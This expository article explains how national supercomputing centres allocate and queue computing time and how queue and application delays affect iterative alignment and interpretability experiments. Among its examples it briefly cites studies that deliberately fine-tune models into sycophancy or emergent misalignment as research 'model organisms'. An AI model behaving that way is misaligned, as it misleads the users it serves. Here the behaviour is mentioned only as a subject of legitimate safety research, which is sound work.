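# Supercomputer allocation practices and iterative machine learning research

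## How national supercomputing centres ration computing time

A national supercomputing centre is a publicly funded facility that runs very large computers for researchers across a country, most of whom use them remotely. Each computer consists of hundreds or thousands of servers that can work in parallel on one problem, an approach called high-performance computing (HPC). Academic users mostly pay nothing for computing time, which the centres ration through proposals and queues. A research group writes a proposal, and an agency or committee awards the group a fixed number of hours to use between two dates. The group's programs then wait in a queue to run.

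Physicists, chemists and climate scientists have worked under these rules for decades. AI researchers now apply to the same centres, including some who work on alignment or interpretability. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal calculations. Both often proceed through many small experiments, and researchers need the result of one before they can design the next.

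### From proposal to saved result

*Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2015) draws on six months spent among the people who use and run the machines at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a US Department of Energy centre in California. The allocation process it describes is still the usual one. The project's leader, often with help from the centre's staff, estimates how many hours the planned work will need in the coming year and requests that many. The department may grant fewer. One scientist, whose group had requested 62 million hours and received 50 million, concluded that they should have requested 75 million.

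The group receives an allocation, which gives a named project the right to use a stated amount of time on a shared machine. The group can use that time only during the award period, which usually lasts a year. NERSC's current award period runs from 21 January 2026 to 19 January 2027.

Centres count computing time in different units. The NERSC scientists in 2015 received time in single-processor hours. The Department of Energy's larger programmes now award node-hours, where a node is one of the servers that make up the machine. For AI work, the GPU-hour is more convenient. It means one graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning) reserved for one hour, whether or not the job keeps it busy. An hour on a node with four GPUs is four GPU-hours. Time spent starting a job also counts against the allocation. Some of the scientists whom Chen and colleagues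 interviewed lost at least an hour at the start of each large run while thousands of nodes loaded the same Python libraries at once.

An allocation is a kind of currency, and having plenty of it does not put anyone on the machine at a given moment. To use it, a member of the group connects over the network to a login node, a front-end computer that all users share for editing code, moving data and preparing work. Heavy calculation there would slow everybody down, so it goes to the compute nodes, which users do not normally operate directly. The way to reach them is a job script, a short text file that lists the nodes, GPUs and memory the work needs, the longest time it may run, and the commands to carry out. Submitting the script creates a batch job, a piece of work that runs from start to finish with nobody at the keyboard. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC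 Systems for Agents*, put the bargain neatly: the user does not ask the machine to run something now, but to run a specified request when the resources come free. (They also use "allocation" for the nodes that a running job occupies, as people who write about schedulers often do. That is a different thing from the award.)

The running time declared in the script is the job's walltime. When a job reaches it, the scheduler, the program that hands out the compute nodes, stops the job, and any unsaved work is lost. Users therefore request more time than they expect to need. One of the NERSC scientists asked for an hour for simulations that typically took 20 minutes, because a few had taken 45. An earlier analysis that Chen and colleagues cite found that 60% of jobs at the centre needed only half the walltime requested for them. This padding can delay a job, since a shorter request fits more easily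 into a gap in the schedule and so may start sooner.

The job now joins the batch queue, the list of submitted jobs that the scheduler starts as the resources they requested become free. The order depends on each centre's policy, which weighs factors such as how long a job has waited and how much computing time its group has recently used. When the job starts, it runs its commands on compute nodes, which it may share with other jobs, and writes its output to a file system that the login nodes can also read. The centre then deducts the time used from the group's allocation. Suppose an interpretability group requests one four-GPU node for two hours and the job finishes in 30 minutes. At the standard rate, the centre deducts two GPU-hours, although the group needed eight available in case the job ran for the full two hours.

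The results can still be lost, because large outputs often go to temporary storage that staff clear periodically. The group has to copy what it wants to keep to permanent disk or tape. A scientist in the NERSC study who had been warned of the next clearance guessed that reading 15 terabytes back from tape would take a week.

### Why proposals and queues

Researchers have to submit proposals because supercomputer time was scarce, and in the early 1980s American academics had almost no access to the fastest machines. Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U* describes how Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, found that most of the hundred or so suitable supercomputers were in private industry or busy with defence work, so he used an American-made Cray-1 at a Max Planck institute in West Germany. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research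 outside medicine, first bought time on existing machines. According to NSF's *Report of the Task Force* (1995), more than 200 projects shared about 5,000 hours in this phase. NSF then founded four centres in 1985 and a fifth in 1986, and the universities around them set up peer-review boards to allocate the time.

A decade later those committees were still allocating computing time "much the same as time on telescopes", in the task force's words, and applicants requested at least twice as much as the centres could supply. Critics of the comparison pointed out that astronomers decide who gets a telescope, whereas a computing committee mixes disciplines and may not know the applicant's field. Applicants who had already won a research grant also faced a second review before they could get the machine time for their research.

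One alternative considered was a voucher scheme, in which NSF's scientific divisions would give researchers "green stamps" along with their grants, to spend at whichever centre served them best. The task force liked the aims but worried that the stamps would eventually be converted to cash. Each researcher would then sensibly spend the cash on a workstation or another student, leaving nobody to pay for the largest machines. This is a good argument for pooling the money, and it still holds for anyone whose problem needs the largest machine. It is much weaker for people with small problems, but the task force held that the centres existed for high-end work rather than to supply the cheapest computing, and it wanted entry-level needs met elsewhere where possible. On that view, a group with two hundred small experiments should have run them on other computers. About 8% of users were getting about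 80% of the computing time.

NSF continued to use merit review to allocate time on its supercomputers. The reviewer manual of XSEDE (2019), the programme that later handled these allocations, traces the practice directly to the mid-1980s.

Batch queues were not the only way to share a supercomputer. According to NERSC's *50 Years of Supercomputing for Science*, the centre that became NERSC wrote a time-sharing system in 1978 that let remote users work with its Cray-1. Other centres adopted it, but batch scheduling suited both the machines and most of their users. *Scheduler Technologies in Support of High Performance Data Analysis* (2016) names NASA's Network Queuing System of 1986 as one of the first batch schedulers. It explains that a scheduler with a backlog of jobs can usually find one that fits the nodes that have just come free.

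In *Interactive and Urgent HPC*, Reuther, Arndt and colleagues (2026) review the field and describe how users worked. The simulations that filled these machines took a long time to prepare. Before a run began, scientists had to settle the parameters, the starting conditions and the grid of points on which the program would solve its equations. The run might then last for hours, days or even months. Jobs started and stopped so seldom that the scheduler had time to plan. Somebody who has spent a month preparing a simulation, and expects it to run for a week, loses little by waiting another day.

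Centres also have a financial reason to keep their machines full. Utilisation is the fraction of a machine's available time that jobs occupy, and Reuther and colleagues report that figures over 95% are common. Centres use these figures to justify the purchase and running costs to their funders. A machine that can start jobs immediately has to keep some nodes idle, which lowers its utilisation. Long queues are therefore partly a result of keeping machines full. A full machine does get more research done per dollar of hardware, though this measure leaves out researchers' time. Many centres have recently relaxed their utilisation targets or excluded certain nodes from the calculation, and a few now prioritise interactive work on most of their machines.

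### The programmes

Seven programmes and institutions account for most of the public computing time at issue here.

- INCITE is the US Department of Energy's programme for the largest projects. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* offers up to 60% of the 2027 time on two machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, and expects awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours.
- ALCC, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, is the same department's programme for riskier work close to its mission and for researchers new to machines of this class. It gives out 10% to 30% of the time at three centres. In July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced over 38 million node-hours for 56 projects, or roughly 680,000 each on average.
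- ACCESS is NSF's programme for sharing out time on supercomputers that are mostly at universities, and the successor to XSEDE.
- The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in 2024 as a pilot in which NSF, other agencies and companies pooled computing time, data and models for AI research and teaching. NSF lists progress in AI interpretability among its goals. The pilot has supported over 800 research projects, and in September 2026 SDSC (2026), the San Diego Supercomputer Center, announced that it would lead the operations centre meant to make the programme permanent.
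- The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is the body through which the European Union and its partner countries buy and run supercomputers together. Its AI Factories are centres built around those machines that offer computing time and technical help to AI developers, including start-ups.
- The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British government's pool of AI supercomputers, which started with Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.
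- CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, belongs to the university ETH Zurich and runs a machine called Alps.

### Three delays

"Waiting for the supercomputer" can mean waiting for an award, for a job to start, or for more time once an award has run out. These waits differ in length and frequency, and a change that shortens one may not affect the others.

Applicants wait months for time to begin, but only once per award. ALCC proposals were due on 26 January 2026 for time that began on 1 July, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*. INCITE closed on 15 June 2026 for time in 2027. If the next round keeps the same calendar, a group that had its idea on 16 June could not start using an award until January 2028. For small requests, INCITE points newcomers to a quicker route through discretionary awards, which are typically under 75,000 node-hours and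 open to applications all year.

The wait before each job is much shorter, ranging from minutes to weeks according to Reuther and colleagues, but it recurs with every run. The total delay depends on whether the runs need each other's results. If a group submits twenty independent runs together, the waits can overlap. If the runs are dependent, meaning each needs the result of the one before, the waits add up, so twenty waits of six hours each delay the work by five days.

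One scientist in the NERSC study used the time a run spent in the queue to set up the next one, and said that with faster queues one would work on one thing after another instead. Waiting time can be used this way only if the next run can be set up without the last one's result. When testing code, each change does depend on the last test, and the same scientist complained that even the special queue for short test jobs was far slower than a workstation. A recent measurement gives an idea of the pace people would otherwise keep. On a Harvard University cluster in July 2026, Zheng and colleagues timed the loop in which a person submits a job, looks at what it did, edits something and submits again, and found a median of 30 minutes. A university cluster is not a national centre, and the sample contains every kind of research, but a half-day queue would make a loop of that length many times longer.

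The last wait begins when a group has spent its hours or the award period ends, and the work stops until somebody grants more. Sometimes staff add hours before a group runs out. Another NERSC scientist had asked for 15 million hours and received 12 million, and staff kept topping up the balance until the total reached 15 million. The extra hours came from projects that had been slow to use theirs, and some programmes now have rules that take time from slow projects. Under the new ALCC schedule in the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10% of its hours by 1 November 2026, four months into the allocation year, forfeits a quarter of its remaining hours. A group that spends those months on small experiments to find out which large one is worth running will have the same low usage as a group that never needed the time.

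## How alignment and interpretability experiments use computing time

An experiment in alignment or interpretability can take two minutes on one GPU or 40 hours on 160. How well it suits a national centre depends on the number of GPUs, the running time, whether an earlier result is needed to design it, and whether a person needs to be there while it runs. The GPU counts and times in this table come from papers published in 2025 and 2026. The last two columns are judgements based on how such experiments work.

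| Experiment | GPUs | Time for one run | Waits for an earlier result? | Person present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and altering activations | 1, or 2 for a large model | 2 minutes to 3 hours | Usually | Very useful while exploring |
| Training a probe | 0 or 1 | Seconds to 8 hours | Needs saved activations | Useful |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | 1 | 13 minutes to 3 hours, longer with more text | Often, between versions | No |
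| Small fine-tuning run | 1 to 4 | 20 minutes to 34 hours | Often, between rounds | Only for the first tests |
| Evaluation with many model calls | 1 or 2 | 5 minutes to over 30 hours | Needs the finished model | No |
| Sweep over settings | 1 or 2 per run, many runs at once | As for the run it repeats | Rarely | No |
| Large training run | 80 or more | 10 to 40 hours, or longer | Needs months of smaller tests | Only if it fails |

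The papers used Nvidia GPUs of several sizes and generations, from the A40 to the much faster H100 and GH200, so their GPU hours are only roughly comparable.

### Reading and altering activations

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally for a given input. To study them, researchers usually run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They feed the model some text and save the activations from a chosen layer. They can also alter the activations to test whether those numbers affect the model's output.

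In activation patching, a common method, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and saves the activations from both. The researcher then reruns the first input, replacing the activations at one layer with those from the second. If the model's answer changes, that layer probably carries information about the difference. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) applies this method to spatial reasoning and reports run times of one to two hours per configuration on A100 GPUs. Simply running a model on 2,000 samples took 10 to 15 minutes.

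Alignment and interpretability experiments need little computing time because they involve little or no training. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests claims about what individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, do. Its experiments took between 22 minutes and about three hours each on an A100, including the time to load the model, and the whole project needed 60 to 80 GPU-hours. The full analysis in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) took even less time, under two minutes per layer on a single GPU. Larger models need more memory, so *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) used two H100s to run a model with 70 billion parameters.

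These experiments use little computing time, but waiting in a queue slows them badly. A researcher who finds that layer 12 matters will next want to know which part of it matters, and cannot specify that run until the first one has finished. When a run takes two minutes, it is natural to use an interactive job, in which the researcher keeps the model loaded and tries one change after another from a notebook. Submitting each change as a batch job would mean waiting in the queue and loading the model again every time.

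### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something about the text or about what the model will do. Training one has two stages with very different computing needs. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the first stage, computing the activations, used a machine with two H100s. The second, training the probes on the saved activations, took up to two hours on one A100. The simple probes in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained in seconds to minutes on a CPU. *Model vs. User* (2026) took longer, at three to eight hours per model, because it tried probes on many layers to find the best one.

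Once the activations are on disk, a group can try a new probe every few minutes. It hardly needs a supercomputer for this if it can copy the files to a smaller machine.

A probe can only find what its designer has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations, x, as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. In the notation of Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an encoder first computes

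z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

where z has at least as many entries as x, and most of them are zero for any given input. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make x̂ as close to x as possible, with a penalty for using too many features. Researchers hope that each entry of z will stand for something a person can recognise.

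The running time depends mainly on how much text the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on. A run in *Aligned Training* (2026) took about 13 minutes on one H100 for 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Chanin's longest runs used 1.5 billion, thirty times as many. These runs can be left unattended, but over a longer period, later runs depend on the results of earlier ones. Researchers make a small change to the method, compare scores on standard benchmarks and build on the version that scored best.

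Chanin trained four similar variants of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from three random starting points (seeds) each. On several benchmark scores, each seed had a different best variant. A group that trains every variant only once may therefore spend its next round improving one that scored best by chance. Training all twelve SAEs takes three times as many GPU-hours as training four, but they can all go into the queue together, so the extra runs need not add another round.

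### Small fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. Alignment researchers often use it to create a bad behaviour so they can study how it arises and what removes it. They call the resulting models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) needed only about 20 examples to make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear.

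Most of these runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps computing needs low by training a small addition to the model and leaving its own parameters unchanged. Runs in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) took one to four hours each on GPUs with 48 GB of memory. *AVCORP* (2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters to detect deception. Fine-tuning it on worked examples took 20 to 24 minutes on one H100, while reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training favours the better ones, took 25 to 34 hours on the same GPU. Both are small experiments for a supercomputing centre, but the same wait in a queue adds proportionally far more to the total time for fine-tuning.

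Computing time can still limit how many times an experiment is repeated on the largest models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used five seeds for its models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and only one for those of 70 billion, "due to compute constraints". Its results for the largest models therefore include no check on how much the seed matters.

An experiment's design determines whether its fine-tuning runs have to wait for each other. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns bad behaviour on one narrow subject starts to misbehave on others. They built twelve datasets by combining three subjects with four tasks, and fine-tuned a model on the harmful answers in each. These twelve runs are independent. The researchers then tried to repair each misaligned model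 with good answers from each of the twelve datasets, which makes 144 combinations. The repair runs need the first twelve models as files, but a group can write the job scripts before seeing any results. It could submit all the jobs at once and have the scheduler hold the repairs until the first twelve runs finish.

### Evaluations and sweeps

Researchers evaluate a model by asking it many questions and scoring the answers, often with a second model. Language models produce text one token at a time, so evaluation can take longer than training. Each evaluation for *AVCORP* took 51 to 91 minutes, at least twice as long as fine-tuning on worked examples. For *Model vs. User*, saving activations took three to six hours per model, while generating all the conversations, with five seeds, took 50 to 200 hours. The probes in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*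 train almost instantly, but sampling an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to a single dataset took 6 to 24 hours on an A100.

An evaluation can't start until the model it tests is ready. After that, one answer seldom depends on another, so a research group can divide the questions among as many GPUs as it can get.

A sweep repeats an experiment over a range of settings, and it too can run in parallel. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a sweep to re-examine an earlier finding that a "student" model sometimes acquires a "teacher" model's preference for an animal after training only on number sequences the teacher wrote. Earlier researchers had set the LoRA rank, which controls the size of the trainable addition to the model, to 8 and found the effect for only a few animals. Nief and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 512. A preference for eagles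 barely transferred at rank 8 but transferred strongly at rank 64, and very high ranks weakened the effect again. A researcher who tested only rank 8 before choosing the next experiment might well have stopped testing eagles.

A sweep like this, with ten ranks and six seeds, has 60 fine-tuning runs per animal, and every student then answers each of 50 questions 100 times. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* examines steering, which pushes a model towards some behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Generating 100 steered responses took four or five minutes, but the project used about 4,000 GPU-hours, mostly on evaluation sweeps.

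GPU-hours are a poor guide to where a queue does the most harm. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* needed about 1,200 GPU-hours for one set of fine-tuning experiments and about 10 for analysis of the models' internals. The fine-tuning runs can mostly wait in the queue at the same time, but in analysis of this kind researchers use one finding to decide what to examine next, so queue delays add up.

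### Large training runs

Fine-tuning a finished model cannot fully answer questions about what it learned from its original training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models misbehave partly because their training text contains so much about misbehaving AI. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on text that differed in its content about AI. Each full run took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on one set of questions.

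*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, adds short reflections to the training text from the start. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters this way took 9.9 hours on 80 GPUs, and training one with 3 billion took 40 hours on 160 GPUs.

Work like this suits a traditional supercomputing centre because, as with a long simulation, the group settles the design beforehand and the work needs many closely connected GPUs at once. In *Beyond Pre-Training*, Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) write from the perspective of CSCS, the Swiss centre, that training a model from scratch fits the usual mission of a supercomputer, while fine-tuning and running models can conflict with batch processing.

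Researchers look for ways to iterate even when an experiment changes base training. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only during the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. Other groups can therefore start from a saved model and try several versions of the final stage without repeating the first 90%.

### Runs that never reach the paper

Published totals understate both the computing time and the number of rounds, because papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) lists 15 to 24 GPU-hours for each of six models, or 90 to 144 in total, but the whole project, including preliminary experiments, used about 250. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways of fine-tuning a model to recognise unsafe prompts, counts all the time billed for its rented machines. The main experiment's training runs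 used 45 of the 109 GPU-hours.

Some of the remaining computing time goes to failed runs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) mentions failed and cancelled jobs, relaunches and extra seeds in addition to the runs it reports. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a total of 2,996 GPU-hours but notes that this is a lower bound, since it assumes that every experiment worked on the first attempt.

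A project can also need more computing time after its paper is reviewed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used roughly 4,200 GPU-hours for experiments added after review, including exploratory runs, although a typical training run took only about six GPU-hours. The team could return to a university cluster, but a group whose computing award had ended by then would have needed a new award.

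### The time to an answer

The delays combine in a simple formula:

T = A + N(W + R + H)

T is the time from starting an application to having an answer. A is the application time, up to the day the group can submit its first job, and N is the number of dependent rounds. Each round consists of a wait in the queue (W), the run (R), and the time somebody spends reading the result and preparing the next run (H). W, R and H are averages over the rounds.

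The time for independent runs isn't multiplied by N, because runs submitted together make up a single round, which ends when the last of them finishes. R still grows if there are too few GPUs to run them all at once. The first batch of runs in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* took 7.1 GPU-hours on four machines, or a little under two hours if the work divided evenly. On one machine it would have taken about seven hours, still in a single round. If each run had depended on the one before, the three extra machines would not have saved any time.

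The formula also shows that the same queue wait matters much more for a short experiment than for a long one. With a six-hour wait, the reinforcement-learning run in *AVCORP*, which takes 25 hours or more, would take less than a quarter longer. The 20-minute fine-tuning run would take 19 times as long. Faster GPUs would hardly help the fine-tuning run, because they only reduce R.

Because researchers work limited hours, project time rises less evenly with queue time than the formula implies. A project might need 20 dependent rounds, each with a half-hour run and half an hour of reading. With no queue, a researcher can finish in two and a half eight-hour days. With a four-hour wait, the second result of the day arrives in the evening, so the researcher completes two rounds a day and the project takes two weeks. With a ten-hour wait, it takes four weeks at one round a day. Cutting a centre's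 typical wait from 20 hours to ten would save almost no time on this kind of work, since the result would arrive before the next morning either way, while cutting it from four hours to ten minutes would save more than a week.

Researchers can reduce N by using more GPU-hours. Suppose a group wants the best layer and strength for steering a model, and each test takes four and a half minutes, about the rate in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. Testing 40 layers at ten strengths with five seeds takes 2,000 tests and 150 hours of running time, all in one round. Testing every fourth layer with one seed takes seven and a half hours, but the group then needs a second round to look closely at the promising region. The full grid suits a large allocation on a busy machine, while the coarse search suits a small allocation with a short queue. Running everything in one round only works for options the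 group can list in advance, such as layers and strengths, and not for explanations it has not thought of yet.

The wait for an award (A) is counted only once, so it matters most to short projects. Waiting five months is tolerable before two years of work, but it is unreasonable for a patching experiment that needs only 60 GPU-hours.

### How quickly people come back with another job

Few studies have measured W, R and H together. The best recent measurements come from the Harvard study by Zheng and colleagues, which mainly examined coding agents, language-model programs that edit files, run commands, look at the output and try again. They collected logs from 7 July to 1 August 2026 on a cluster with about 2,000 GPUs, where 1,611 users submitted 7.1 million jobs and used 724,120 GPU-hours.

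Agents work through their users' accounts, so the researchers had to infer whether a person or an agent was acting. They monitored processes on the login nodes and attributed a process to an agent if a known agent program had started it, and to a person if it came from an interactive terminal that no agent had started. Users of coding agents made up 19.5% of the observed users but accounted for 55.8% of submissions and 42.7% of GPU-hours.

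Agents also resubmitted jobs faster than people, with a median time of 16.3 minutes against 30.1. They resubmitted within ten minutes 37.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% for people, but the gap had nearly disappeared by three hours (91.3% against 88.8%). Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, and usually tried again after cancelling. About a third of the agents' jobs finished within a minute.

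These comparisons have weaknesses, some of which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. People who use agents may differ from those who do not, so some of the difference may reflect users who were already heavy users before they adopted an agent. The monitoring misses very short processes, and the figures cover less than four weeks in summer. Most importantly, the figures come from a university cluster, so 16 or 30 minutes can't be taken as the pace at a national centre, where users have to go through its own queue and may plan their work around it.

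The measurements suggest that H is shrinking. Saving 14 minutes in a half-hour loop nearly doubles the pace. If every job first waited six hours, the same saving would shorten the loop by less than 4%. Agents still have one advantage in a slow queue, because they can pick up results at night and on weekends.

### The same pattern in older records

Short runs on a single GPU were common in machine learning well before coding agents. *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2022) covers 125 days of use on SuperCloud, a 448-GPU machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed for both prototyping and finished programs. The median GPU job ran for 30 minutes, and 84% of jobs used one GPU. About 70% of GPU jobs started within a minute, partly because the operators had bought enough GPUs to meet demand.

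Li and colleagues sorted the jobs by how they ended. Jobs that finished normally, which they called mature, used only 39% of the GPU-hours. Jobs that users stopped early, usually because the settings looked unpromising, made up 18% of jobs but used 34% of the GPU-hours. This sorting is rough because an exploratory run can also finish normally, so if anything it undercounts exploration.

Their figures for interactive work help explain why centres are wary of it. Long sessions that ran until their time limit were 3.5% of jobs but used 18% of the GPU-hours, and in at least three-quarters of them the GPU's average utilisation was zero to the nearest per cent. Measured by utilisation, a GPU that sits idle while a researcher thinks is wasted, even if keeping the session open saves a week of queueing.

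*Cross-System Analysis of Job Characterization and Scheduling in Large-Scale Computing Clusters* (Zhang, Soundar Raj and colleagues, 2024) compares jobs on scientific supercomputers with jobs on company clusters for deep learning. The median job ran for about 1.5 hours on the American supercomputers Mira and Blue Waters, but for 12 minutes on Microsoft's Philly cluster and 90 seconds on Helios, a cluster at the Chinese company SenseTime. Users requested a single GPU for around 80% of the jobs on the two company clusters, and over 1,000 processor cores for more than half of the jobs on Mira. The company records date from 2017 and 2020, so the exact times are weak evidence about current models.

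Most AI jobs on Philly and Helios were short, but those lasting more than a day used the largest share of the GPU time. Jobs outside AI also went unfinished. About 30% of the jobs on Mira failed or ended early, and no more than 70% of jobs finished normally on any of the five machines in the study.

Zhang and colleagues also found that users on most of the machines requested fewer resources when the queue was long. On Philly, nearly all jobs were for a single GPU when more than 3,000 jobs were waiting, compared with fewer than 80% when fewer than 1,000 were waiting. On the two deep-learning clusters, users also submitted shorter jobs at busy times. Because job records show what people chose to run given the queue, a centre that plans from its own logs may underestimate demand for experiments that the queue discourages.

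## Applying for time: proposals, review and faster routes

A research group needs project approval before it can submit its first job. Approval takes from a day to most of a year, and much of the difference comes from the access route. Programmes usually offer several routes, each with its own size limits, form of review and eligibility rules.

### A full application, step by step

INCITE holds one competition a year, and it accepted proposals for 2027 between 8 April and 15 June 2026. Applicants can expect a decision in early November and an award that begins on 1 February 2027 (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). A successful group that applied on the last day will therefore wait seven and a half months for its award to begin.

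The work begins earlier, because applicants have to show that their program runs well on the machine they want. Those without an account first ask the computing centre for a small discretionary award, and Berrill and colleagues advise asking at least two months before the deadline. A newcomer who took that advice would have started in mid-April, nine and a half months before the award begins.

The main part of the proposal is a narrative of up to 15 pages. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggests about four pages on why the research matters, six on its aims and milestones, and five on the computing. Applicants add a one-page summary, a management plan, short biographies and a table of milestones. INCITE will not review a proposal without the milestone table.

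Each proposal then goes through two reviews. Staff at the computing centres carry out a technical assessment, which covers whether the team is ready to use the machine and whether the work suits it. Panels of outside scientists judge the importance of the research, the method, the team and the size of the request, and a separate data and AI panel may also read the proposal. An awards committee of INCITE's manager and senior staff from the centres then chooses the projects, starting from the panels' rankings. INCITE gives potential impact the most weight and uses the technical assessment to check that the highest-ranked teams could use the time.

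Researchers normally request more hours than are available, so the committee works out how far it can cut each request and still leave a useful project. Applicants can appeal against a procedural mistake, but not against the panel's view of their science. Successful applicants' institutions must sign a user agreement before anyone can log in.

For 2026, INCITE's 109 reviewers read 142 proposals and judged 88% of them worth supporting. INCITE made 75 awards, so about 50 proposals that reviewers thought worth supporting received no time. Requests for Frontier came to 2.2 times the available hours. INCITE accepted 19 of the 20 proposals to renew a project for another year, compared with 56 of the 122 new proposals.

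The Department of Energy's other programme, ALCC, has a similar but shorter application process. DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* gives an opening date of 17 November 2025 and a decision date of 29 May 2026, four months after the January deadline and a month before the allocations began. ALCC also requires a 15-page narrative and a milestone table. Outside experts and the department's own programme managers review the proposals, and the department considers its priorities in the final choice. For this round, the Office of Science dropped the pre-proposal it had previously required.

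In Europe, EuroHPC has two routes for large scientific projects. Regular Access takes four months from the deadline to a decision and Extreme Scale Access takes six, according to both *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, from the Czech national supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, and EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). Each route has two deadlines a year, so missing one adds months to the wait. IT4Innovations lists the 2026 deadlines for Regular Access as 30 March and 4 September, so a group that was ready on 31 March would wait until about January 2027 for a decision. The Extreme Scale deadlines are 4 May and 19 October, and a group that just missed the first would wait more than eleven months.

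### What reviewers ask for

Applicants for large awards have to prove that their program makes good use of many nodes. One way is a strong-scaling test, in which they run the same problem on more and more nodes. If T(n) is the running time on n nodes, the efficiency is

E(n) = T(1) / (n × T(n))

A training run that takes 16 hours on one node and 2.5 hours on eight has an efficiency of 16 / (8 × 2.5), or 80%. It uses 20 node-hours instead of 16, but the result arrives 13.5 hours sooner. In a weak-scaling test, the problem grows with the number of nodes, so each node has the same amount of work. The running time should stay constant, and the efficiency is T(1) / T(n). AI researchers may plot the number of training examples processed per second instead, but INCITE also wants them to explain what the larger run would add scientifically.

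A patching experiment on one GPU has no such scaling curve. A sweep would scale almost perfectly because its runs do not communicate with each other, but it raises the objection that a smaller machine could do the same work. Berrill and colleagues say that a large set of loosely connected runs may qualify if it would otherwise take impossibly long and the team has software to manage it. If the team could split up the runs and finish in reasonable time on a smaller machine, their answer is "probably no".

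Applicants must also justify the total hours they request. They list how many runs they plan, on how many nodes and for how long, then link the runs to the milestone table, which gives each milestone's node-hours, storage, software, tasks, dates and any dependence on other milestones. Berrill and colleagues report that reviewers have marked down proposals that did not show a well-thought-out plan for using the hours.

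INCITE's format allows for exploration. Its suggested description of runs starts with exploratory ones, and applicants can include development work if they estimate how much computing time it will take. But they have to say how many exploratory runs they need and when those runs will finish.

### Why exploratory work struggles

A group studying emergent misalignment could easily fill in a milestone table for the 144 repair runs described earlier, since it knows all the combinations in advance. A group looking for the part of a model that causes deception knows only what its first few experiments will be. It could invent the remaining rows, as experienced applicants probably do to some extent, but INCITE then tracks the project against those invented rows.

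The rating scale that INCITE (2026) gives its reviewers also favours settled methods. To be rated "Excellent", a proposal needs a method that is "very appropriate and well developed". The next rating down, "Very Good", allows that "exploration of new techniques may be required". INCITE rejects more than half of new proposals, though it considers most of them worth supporting, so even a small difference in rating could well decide the outcome.

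Size is an even greater obstacle. INCITE may consider a request too small if it is below 20% of the average award. At the low end of the expected range, 500,000 node-hours, that threshold is 100,000 node-hours, or 400,000 GPU-hours on Frontier's four-GPU nodes. The four full training runs in *Alignment Pretraining* together used only a fifth of that. INCITE makes an exception for algorithm development that needs a large part of the machine for a short time, but this does not help someone who needs one GPU for three months.

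Several safety groups could combine their small experiments into one large request, but INCITE also discourages this unless the proposal explains how the parts depend on each other and why they need this kind of machine. It calls a loose collection of experiments an "umbrella proposal".

### The case for review

INCITE has good reasons to be demanding. Berrill and colleagues value the average award of computing time at several million dollars. A scaling test costs very little by comparison and can reveal that a program runs no faster on 1,000 nodes than on 100. Without the test, a group could waste most of its award, and nobody else could use those hours.

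Published criteria also give outsiders a chance. INCITE accepts applicants from any country, whoever funds their research, and sets aside 10% of its time for people within ten years of their PhD who have not led an INCITE project before. For 2026, 13 of 37 early-career applicants won awards, together receiving 16% of the program's time. A director who handed out hours to promising people without published criteria would probably struggle to show that the choice was fair. When about 50 good proposals have to be rejected, their applicants deserve some explanation of why.

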